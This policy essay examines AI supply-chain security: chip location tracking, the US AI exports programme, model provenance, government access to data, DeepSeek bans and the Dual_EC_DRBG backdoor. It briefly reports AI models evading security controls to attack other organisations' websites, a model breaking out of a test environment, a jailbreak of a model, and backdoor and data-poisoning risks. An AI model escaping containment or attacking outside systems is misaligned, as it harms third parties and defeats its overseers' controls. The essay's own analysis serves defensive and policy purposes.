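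The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June would require exporters to be able to verify that nobody has diverted their chips to a country such as China. They could do this through on-site audits, through statements from a trusted company that every chip is accounted for, or by pinging the chip. In a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* the speed of the signal, the chip can be no further away than:

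*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of the server that contacted it. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so a chip in China can't pass for one in Ireland unless someone copies the secret key that identifies it. A slow network can make a chip that hasn't been moved look too far away, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

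Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia has sales to protect, but its argument against a kill switch is a good one. Its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and anyone who stole the means to switch them off could do enormous damage.

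The argument is much weaker against a system that only reports where a chip is. Huizenga's amendment states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, physical changes to the hardware or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, but it does not ban them. The amendment also directs the department to study stronger measures later, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and to consider whether they would create new vulnerabilities. A foreign customer could reasonably ask what later rules will contain.

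Nvidia already sells software, Fleet Intelligence, that reports the location and condition of GPUs but can't disable them or change how they work, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Customers install it themselves and can read its code. Because it was optional at first, smugglers could decline it, making it nearly useless against them.

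On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This makes it hard to accept the chip industry's warning in March that tracking might be infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could track chips.

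Some of Nvidia's other customers are therefore now partly subject to the tracking that Beijing complained about, although they know about the software and can inspect it. The software sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Even without a shutdown function, the software creates a central record of where other countries keep their computing power, which would interest intelligence services. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a similar record of every exported chip and its user, but would exempt chips inside the United States.

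The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Rep. Huizenga's office, argues that better checks could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

### How chips compare with models

An altered circuit aimed at one particular model is less plausible than a poisoned base model, because the attacker needs access to the chip's design and, later, to the finished model. Malicious firmware is more plausible, since the supplier can legitimately update the product after the sale. It would suit an attacker who wants to copy data or stop a machine, but tampering with the weights would be a better way to make a model write subtly insecure code for certain customers.

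Trojans in circuits are also harder to find than trojans in models. Everyone who downloads a model gets an identical file, so a discovery by one laboratory protects all the others. Grinding down a chip to inspect it destroys it and reveals little about the rest of the shipment. If someone had altered 1 per cent of a large shipment, a laboratory that examined 10 chips at random would find no altered chips about 90 per cent of the time, even if its inspections were perfect. Firmware falls in between, because researchers can copy and share it but must inspect each update.

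Chips cost far more to replace than models. A company that loses confidence in its base model can download another and repeat its fine-tuning and tests, keeping its data and machines. Replacing chips means buying new hardware, waiting for delivery and rewriting software tuned to the old ones. Removing Huawei's telecom equipment was so expensive because of a larger version of the same problem. Buyers therefore have good reason to be stricter about chips before they sign a contract, even if they think a trojan is unlikely. They can also choose models and chips separately, for example by running Qwen on American chips or an American open-weight model on Ascend.

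## What does adopting the American AI stack protect users from?

The American AI stack protects users well against their data reaching servers in China. It also protects them against a backdoor from a Chinese developer, as long as the model is built on an American base model. The published rules of the US export programme don't require anyone to show that it is. The stack protects users much less against hackers who break into the supplier, and it gives the US government more power over their data and access.

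How much a buyer gains from switching also depends on what it uses now. A ministry whose staff type into DeepSeek's website has a lot to gain. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't send its data to anyone, but would have to send it to a provider if it moved to a hosted American model.

### What the programme offers

The US Commerce Department began setting up the American AI Exports Program in October 2025, when its export agency, the International Trade Administration (2025), asked for public comments. The agency's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the detailed rules in April 2026. Companies apply in groups led by an American company, and Commerce puts the packages it approves on a menu that US officials offer to foreign buyers.

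Each package has to cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, data storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for those models
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care or government administration

The International Trade Administration (2026) reports that 78 applications arrived by the deadline. Commerce approved the first 33 packages on 16 November and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, with several leading more than one, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Approval brings diplomatic help, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing, but no contract.

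The business software company Salesforce leads one of the groups. Its package runs on the company's own cloud architecture on US infrastructure, and its AI agents use models from both Salesforce and other companies, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

The domestic-content rule applies only to hardware. Commerce presumes that a package meets the rule if US content makes up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, but it can still reject such a package or accept one that falls short.

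Value is a poor guide to security, although this rule is sensible for supporting American factories. Suppose a $300,000 server contains a $100 management controller through which an intruder could take over the whole machine. The controller accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the server's value, so where it was made barely affects the calculation.

No Chinese company can be a member, subcontractor or local partner, but a package can contain a Chinese company's hardware if the applicants disclose it. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) therefore calls the exclusion of Chinese technology "near total".

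Companies from partner countries can join, but an American-owned company normally has to own the model. An open-weight model can have a foreign owner if an American-owned company deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports it, so an American firm could build a package around a model from France's Mistral.

In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" instead of an American company provide the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. LG could in principle supply the model for a South Korean package but not for a Japanese one.

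The security conditions are fairly light. The lead company has to describe its privacy and security measures and name the American or comparable cybersecurity standards they meet. Commerce gives two examples from NIST, which cover things like who can log in, how a company monitors its network and how it recovers from an attack. Buyers need these controls, but can't tell from them what a model learned in training. Commerce doesn't ask applicants to scan models for backdoors, measure how easily an attacker can hijack them or disclose their training data.

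### Who checks the model's ancestry?

Commerce calls the packages "vetted", but its published rules focus on who owns a model, not on which base model the developer started from. The rules exclude open-weight models that Chinese companies developed. This clearly covers Qwen as Alibaba publishes it, but it is much less clear whether the rules also exclude a model that an American company has fine-tuned from Qwen.

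Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. An American company developed Composer 2 and keeps its weights private, so on a literal reading of the rules it seems to pass the ownership test and escape the ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department could still reject it by treating the Chinese base model as part of the package, or on general national-interest grounds. But the department would first have to know about the base model, which Cursor didn't name at launch.

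The application form requires applicants to name their largest outside suppliers of hardware, data and applications, but not of models. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* give several reasons why an application might fail, including ownership problems, weak cybersecurity and criminal investigations over export controls, but using a Chinese base model is not one of them.

The national-champion exception leaves another gap, because Commerce can waive the ban on Chinese open-weight models for these companies. Commerce seems very unlikely to waive it for Qwen itself, but a hypothetical package for Japan built around Rakuten AI 3.0 would be a harder case. Rakuten developed the model but evidently started from DeepSeek's, and a partner country might put forward this kind of model as its champion.

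The same problem is harder to see in applications. Commerce checks the ownership of the company that supplies an application, but the application may use several models, and its maker may change them after approval. Nothing suggests that the outside models in Salesforce's package are Chinese, but a careful buyer would still ask for a list of them and the base model each was built on.

Even if everything in a package is American in origin, the buyer doesn't have to use all of it. The rules allow a sale to include only some of the layers, and since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for single deals without offering a full stack. A customer could therefore buy American chips and cloud services and run the Chinese model Qwen on them.

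Many American companies already do something similar. Airbnb's customer-service agent uses Qwen, and the company told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Citing the House investigation, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of the tokens American users sent through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, and that most of those models were Chinese. If "most" means more than half of the tokens, Chinese models handled at least 30 per cent of this American traffic. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, but American suppliers clearly don't always provide American models.

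### What changes for the user

Five common arrangements differ in who holds the user's prompts, who can cut off access and whether the user can examine the model:

| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts | Who can cut off access | Can the buyer examine the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek, in China | DeepSeek or the Chinese government | Only if DeepSeek has published the same version |
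| Qwen on an American cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company or the US government | Yes |
| Qwen on the buyer's own machines | The buyer | Nobody, once the buyer has a copy | Yes |
| A closed American model | The American company | The company or the US government | No |
| An American open-weight model on the buyer's own machines | The buyer | Nobody, once the buyer has a copy | Yes |

Leaving DeepSeek's service does the most to protect users' data. Airbnb gets much of the same protection while using Chinese model weights, because its providers hold the data in the United States. This fits Samm Sacks's argument that who owns and operates the server matters more than who made the model. Agents with network access are a partial exception, as Cohere's test of Qwen3.8 showed.

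The export programme adds some protection by barring Chinese-owned companies from supplying the data systems, security software and applications, all of which may handle customers' information. This saves buyers from having to check each supplier's ownership, as they would if they assembled a system from separate products.

Using an American base model removes the risk that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor on its government's orders, but not the risk that outsiders planted one by poisoning the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer puts the chance of a deliberate backdoor at 3 per cent for a Chinese developer and 0.5 per cent for an American one, and the chance of poisoning by outsiders at 1 per cent for either. Switching would cut the total chance of a backdoor from about 4 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. The benefit would be much smaller for a buyer who thinks most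 of the risk comes from outsiders.

A buyer who chooses a closed American model also loses the ability to inspect it. American open-weight models such as gpt-oss avoid that trade-off, but there are fewer to choose from. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance customers want. Their report also found, according to Uren, that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through paid services. A ministry with a small budget may therefore have to choose between a model from a safer source and one it can afford to run widely.

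An American model can also misbehave without a backdoor. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, as Ding and Anderson note. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British test environment too, though it didn't try to attack other companies' sites. Buyers need to limit what an agent can reach, whichever country its developer is in.

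### When someone breaks into a trusted supplier

Hackers can attack users through an honest supplier in a friendly country. The best-known case involves SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helped thousands of companies and government agencies manage their networks.

Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion. They hid malicious code in updates, which SolarWinds, unaware of the code, digitally signed and sent out in the spring of 2020. About 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers then chose the most interesting targets and went further into the networks of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

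None of the usual checks on a supplier would have prevented the SolarWinds attack. The company was American, the malicious update carried its genuine signature, and customers installed it by following the standard advice to update promptly.

In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and the US ambassador to China. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft couldn't establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

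This case particularly weakens the argument that buying American keeps data away from China. Chinese hackers read the then commerce secretary's email by exploiting a weakness in a major Microsoft product. The Commerce Department now promotes Microsoft as the leader of an approved export package.

A hosted AI model would be just as attractive a target. An attacker with a stolen key might read many customers' prompts, which can contain private code, contracts and internal documents. If the attacker could also alter the model, they might plant a backdoor for all customers at once, and the customers couldn't compare the weights with an earlier copy. With 19 companies leading 33 packages, a single break-in could affect buyers in many countries.

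A company that downloads weights and runs them itself avoids this kind of attack, at least until its next download, because nobody can change its copy from outside. But it then has to defend its own servers, and most companies are worse at that than Microsoft, so running a model locally protects against a compromised supplier only if the company can secure those servers reasonably well.

### Surveillance by the supplier's own government

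The US government can also obtain users' data from American providers. The 2018 CLOUD Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid US legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad. If a German company stores data in an American provider's Frankfurt data centre, a US warrant may require the provider to hand it over.

Congress passed the act while Microsoft was fighting in court against handing over emails stored in Ireland. The act gave the US government the power it wanted, but Microsoft had been able to resist in open court for years, which a Chinese company could hardly do. American investigators also generally need a judge to approve a warrant in the specific case before they can obtain the contents of communications.

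Foreigners have weaker protections against intelligence gathering. In 2008, Congress authorised US agencies to collect the communications of non-Americans abroad and to compel American providers to help. A court approved the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. Such collection is probably a bigger concern for an ally's foreign ministry than criminal warrants are.

American providers can't promise to keep foreign users' data from the US authorities. In June 2025, a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. Carniaux answered under oath that he couldn't, though he added that it had never happened.

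Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. A customer can encrypt a stored file and keep the key, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. But a model has to process the prompt in readable form, so a hosted provider normally has access to it at least briefly. After that, the exposure depends on how long the provider keeps it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The reason was good, but the policy also meant that a government could request a month of stored data.

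American government access to user data still differs from Chinese government access. A company in an allied country may reasonably prefer a government that shares its country's defence interests and has to deal with independent courts. But that preference is political, and some buyers may not share it. A defence ministry might accept American access that an aircraft maker competing with Boeing would not. Running an American open-weight model on the buyer's own machines largely avoids the problem, because the model's developer never receives the data.

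### The Fable 5 shutdown

The US government showed on 12 June 2026 how quickly it could cut off access to American models. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

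Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including American customers. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic said it had to shut the models down to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

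Anthropic had obvious reasons to play down the problem, and the government had given it only spoken evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right about the jailbreak. Either way, customers lost a service overnight because of a dispute they had no part in.

The government lifted the order on 1 July, 19 days after issuing it. In a year with no other outages, a 19-day outage would leave a service available about 94.8 per cent of the time. Cloud companies often promise 99.9 per cent, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

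The shutdown probably did little lasting damage, mainly because the models were so new. Anthropic had published the models' system card, which describes their safety tests, only three days earlier. According to the card, Fable 5 was already deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but hardly any of them could have rebuilt important work around it in that time. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before.

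A company that had spent a year building on Fable 5 would have been in much more trouble. It might have adjusted thousands of prompts to the model, tested the model's answers for regulators and connected it to internal systems. Going back to an older model would have meant repeating much of that work, and the older model might not have been good enough.

The order made no exception for America's allies, which is its most troubling detail for them. A British hospital and a Chinese ministry lost access on the same terms. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

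At the time, Commerce was still inviting companies to join its export programme, and applications didn't close for another 18 days. The programme's rules don't guarantee buyers continued access, and they state that approval of a package doesn't guarantee an export licence for what is in it.

The terms can also change for chips. On 19 November, three days after announcing the approved packages, Commerce began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that buyers in these countries are more likely than most to pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers the United Arab Emirates, except for approved companies.

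The five-country requirement exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions, so an American cloud company can expand in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one. Customers in Singapore can still rent American computing power, but owning it will be harder, and rented access is easier to cut off. This may not reassure AI Singapore, which has already replaced Llama with Qwen.

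The same rule removed the Biden administration's control on exports of AI model weights. That is good news for foreign users of American models, though it may not prevent another order like the one in June. The government had never enforced that control, so the June order probably relied on some other legal power.

### Losing access to Chinese models

Nobody can do to a downloaded copy of Qwen what the US government did to Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

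Access to future versions is much less certain. According to Ding and Anderson, the export ban that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. It might also limit exports of "world-leading" models, which could include the ones foreign developers most want. The proposal is still a draft, and its effect will depend heavily on how officials define "world-leading".

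Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after a security review and warnings to organizations whose systems had flaws.

Alibaba may have withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model mainly for commercial reasons, rather than because of the export proposal, since it can earn more from a model that customers have to rent. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that China has been giving models away to make other countries dependent and that the "monetization phase has begun". Whatever the reason, foreign developers don't get the upgrade they expected.

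This kind of loss is slower than the Fable 5 shutdown but may last longer. If Alibaba never published another strong model, a company with a product based on Qwen3.6-27B would notice nothing at first. After a year or two, competitors with newer models might do better work at lower cost, and nobody at Alibaba would be fixing newly discovered weaknesses in the old model. The company would then have to move to another base model and repeat its fine-tuning and tests.

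The user would at least have time to switch models. AI Singapore's move to Qwen suggests that a capable team can change base models when it chooses to. Anthropic's customers had no notice. For a hospital or a power company, a year's warning is valuable even if the replacement costs just as much.

Allies might also lose access to the best models from both countries. Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from general release because of its cyber abilities and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. If both governments treat their strongest models as strategic assets, a country without its own will depend on others to grant it access.

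### The defenders' best case

The strongest argument for the American stack is how American companies and agencies respond to breaches. In the SolarWinds case, the American security company FireEye discovered the malicious code while investigating a break-in at its own network, and told the public. The US government ordered federal agencies that same day to disconnect the affected software, and SolarWinds issued a clean version. In 2023, the State Department noticed an intrusion in its email logs and alerted Microsoft, which later gave more customers free access to such logs.

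By contrast, Cohere had to look for the cause of the Qwen upload without an explanation from Alibaba. An ally's security agency can share secret warnings with Washington and expect an American supplier to cooperate, but it can expect little such cooperation from Beijing.

A hosted American model is also easier to support and patch. A provider that learns of a new attack can change its filters for all customers within hours, while someone who runs open weights has to hear about the attack, build a defence and install it. But the same control lets the provider, or someone who has broken into its systems, change the model without the customer noticing.

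Legal recourse is a real but limited advantage of the American stack. A customer can sue an American supplier in a court that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't control, whereas open-weight licences usually disclaim all warranties. Yet SolarWinds' $26 million settlement went to its shareholders, not to the customers whose networks were hacked. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of the board that had criticised Microsoft.

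The case for adopting the American stack has better evidence on hijacking than on backdoors. In the US government's 2025 tests, agents built on leading American models resisted hijacking far better than agents built on DeepSeek's. A buyer who wants an agent to read email from strangers therefore has a good reason to prefer the American models, even if no Chinese developer has ever planted a backdoor.

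Uren is less convinced by the warnings about hidden flaws. He calls the House report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have problems that are hard to detect. He is more reassured by the approach of the food-delivery company DoorDash, which treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that files haven't changed and uses several overlapping safeguards. These measures work equally well on an American model, so they protect users better than choosing a model by its country of origin.

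The programme may not change many decisions. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use it for economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that companies would make anyway. If Microsoft sells a cloud service to a customer who would have bought it without the programme, nobody is safer. The programme reduces dependence on China only when it persuades a buyer who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese system.

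### Europe's case for mixing suppliers

Many Europeans would rather not depend entirely on either country. They had reason to worry before the Fable 5 order. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US government imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Whatever happened to Khan's account, the case showed European officials that a political dispute with Washington could affect an institution's everyday software.

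Mixing suppliers helps most with loss of access. If two services are each unavailable 5 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05²), or less than one day a year. But two American services aren't independent if the US government can bar foreigners from both with one order, so a backup against such an order has to come from another country or run on the buyer's own machines.

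Using more suppliers, however, increases the risk of a leak if they hold the same documents. If two suppliers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious break-in during a year, the chance that hackers get the documents from at least one is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent. A buyer who uses several suppliers should therefore avoid giving every document to all of them.

Both problems shrink if the backup is a downloaded model that the buyer has already tested and connected to its own systems. A European company could use a closed American model for most of its work and keep a Mistral model ready on its own servers. It would probably get weaker results while using the backup, and it would have to pay for hardware it hopes not to need.

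## Do bans, standards and provenance records control the risk?

Bans, standards and provenance records each control part of the risk. A ban can stop data from reaching the developer it names, and a provenance record can expose tampering that happens after a model's release, but neither shows that the original training was clean. Limiting what a model can access or change protects better against hidden faults, and it works on models from any country.

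### What the DeepSeek order covers

Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, signed the order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, but his department (DHS) did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk. He acted under a 2018 supply-chain law, on the advice of a council that includes the Justice, Defense and Commerce departments, according to GovInfo.

IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order's removal requirement covers more products than its purchasing ban. Civilian agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Taken literally, an agency could still buy a third-party tool built on DeepSeek, but would have to remove it at once.

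The phrase "developed using" is unclear. CNews' *Власти США запретили сами себе ПО, созданное с помощью DeepSeek* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Register, notes that it could refer to a program that sends requests to a DeepSeek model, or one that merely contains some code a DeepSeek model wrote. It could also refer to a product built on fine-tuned DeepSeek weights, such as Rakuten AI 3.0. On that reading, agencies would also have to remove R1 1776, even though an American company retrained it and anyone can run it on American servers.

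DHS's wording seems to cover weights that an agency runs on its own machines, since a model that DeepSeek trained is presumably a DeepSeek product. The department's reasons apply much less well to local copies. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes most of them, and all of those concern the hosted service: DeepSeek's servers are in China, its accounts collect personal information, it may track users' devices, and prompts typed into its applications may carry sensitive data to China. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and criticised the order, still told The Register that there were good reasons to keep DeepSeek's app and servers out of government systems.

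Two of the cited risks do apply to local weights. According to MeriTalk, DHS warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, but every language model can do that. DHS also warned that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". In the passage that TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes, DHS supports this second warning with research that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are almost no evidence that weights on an agency's own server are unsafe.

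The order names only one developer, DeepSeek. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The accusation is about copying, so it doesn't show that the six are equally dangerous to use. But the argument from Chinese law applies to all of them, and the order still lets agencies use Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Moonshot's Kimi, or the SEA-LION model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

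The 2018 law also applies to domestic suppliers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon has used it against Anthropic, along with another supply-chain power that a federal court has temporarily blocked in that case. An order under this law therefore reflects the government's judgement of a supplier, not necessarily a test that found a hidden fault in the product.

### How an agency would find the products

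Network logs are the easiest place to look for software that calls DeepSeek's own service, though even this can take some work. A Transportation Department official told FedScoop that the department had trouble at first blocking all of the application's web addresses (*Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*). The logs are less useful when a program goes through a broker such as OpenRouter or Vercel AI Gateway, because the user may not know which model answered.

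A model that runs locally sends nothing to DeepSeek, so an agency would need the model's files to trace its lineage. If the supplier keeps the weights private, the agency mostly has to ask the supplier. No reliable method can identify which model wrote a piece of code, so an agency could not enforce the broadest reading of "developed using".

The government relies on its suppliers for much of the search for DeepSeek products. Contractors covered by the relevant clauses must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied these products or used them to carry out a contract, and must report any they find within three business days, according to the law firm Wiley's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026). Under federal purchasing rules, a reasonable inquiry covers only information the company already has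 and doesn't require an audit. A reseller can therefore comply fully without reporting a DeepSeek-based product if it never learned which base model its supplier used.

Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If DHS counted from the date of signature, the period ended on 22 September, nearly four weeks before the order became public. Agencies presumably had copies before the deadline, but a supplier with a DeepSeek-based product would have had no chance to help argue for keeping it.

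The order probably did little to change agencies' use of the hosted service, because many had already blocked it. The Agriculture Department told FedScoop in June 2025 that it had seen one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January. The third-party clause could matter more if it leads agencies to find products whose users didn't know what they were running. DHS could show whether it does by publishing how many such products agencies find, without naming the suppliers.

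A separate purchasing rule took effect the day DHS released the order and may be more useful for tracing models. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government, now holds contractors responsible for the language models in the systems they sell, even when another company controls the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the information a contractor may need from the model's provider, including system changes, security incidents and modifications for foreign governments. The clause applies to models from any country, but it exempts products in which the language model is only incidental, and a contractor can pass on only what the provider discloses.

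### Wider and narrower bans

The US defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, goes further for the Pentagon. It names DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and allows restrictions on AI from other companies in rival countries, including those on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to that list on 8 June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Pentagon's rule could therefore cover Alibaba's Qwen models, which the civilian order does not.

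The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have also issued their own orders against DeepSeek. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) that these orders give no reasons, and that the civilian order covers more products because it includes those developed using DeepSeek.

Allied governments acted earlier and mostly restricted the hosted service. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). That month, Australia told all federal government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services. New York's governor banned the application from state devices and networks around the same time, according to Inside Government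 Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

The Czech Republic made the most useful distinction. When its cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek in July 2025, it exempted open models that outsiders can examine and that run locally without contacting the company's servers. The ban therefore targets the risk with the strongest evidence, which is data flowing to China. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, but an agency can enforce it with a firewall.

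### What people mean by "standards"

When American officials say they want the world to adopt American AI as the standard, they mean market share. Engineers mean a technical specification that lets different companies' products work together. Security auditors mean a list of requirements that someone independent has to check. A product can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others, and the evidence for each differs a good deal.

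There is little evidence that market share by itself makes users safer. The large American phone companies used almost no Huawei equipment, yet in 2024 the US government disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine telecom companies. The hackers relied partly on stolen passwords and on known flaws in equipment from Cisco, an American company. The breaches show that a network with trusted suppliers can still be highly vulnerable to the rival its owner was worried about. Avoiding Huawei may still have helped, because its equipment might have made the hackers' work even easier.

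Technical specifications have a better record, at least against ordinary malicious code. Model developers once commonly shared weights in a Python format called pickle, which can run code on the user's computer when the file loads. Hugging Face then promoted a replacement, safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. A user who loads weights from a safetensors file avoids this attack no matter who made the file, although the weights may still contain a backdoor.

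A specification can also spread a weakness to everyone who adopts it. The clearest case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US standards agency NIST published it in 2006, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped to design it.

The method keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible. In each round, the generator takes the horizontal coordinate, *x*, of two products:

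output = *x*(*sQ*)

next secret number = *x*(*sP*)

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person can use an output to recover the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the attacker the next secret number, which is enough to predict every later output. The real method drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

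Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. Nobody outside the NSA could tell whether the agency knew *d*, and the agency has never confirmed that it did. NIST removed the method from its standard in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had strengthened the suspicion that the NSA knew *d*. By then, the security company RSA had made the method the default in a widely used software library.

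Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had put Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls using its own *Q*. In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced that *Q* with another. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then decrypt private traffic through the firewalls. Juniper didn't announce the problem until December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, that the intruders belonged to a group linked to the Chinese government.

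If that is right, Chinese hackers turned a suspected American backdoor against users of American equipment by changing a single number. An ally that had adopted the American standard in good faith would have been exposed to both governments. Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness early because the specification was public. But publication alone didn't protect anyone, because NIST and users of the standard were slow to act on the warning.

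### What Britain learned from Huawei's source code

Britain's experience with Huawei is the closest test of independently checked requirements. In 2010 a centre opened near Oxford to examine the Huawei equipment in British networks. Huawei paid for it and employed the staff, who held British security clearances and had access to the company's source code. A board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later began to report each year on the Huawei centre's work.

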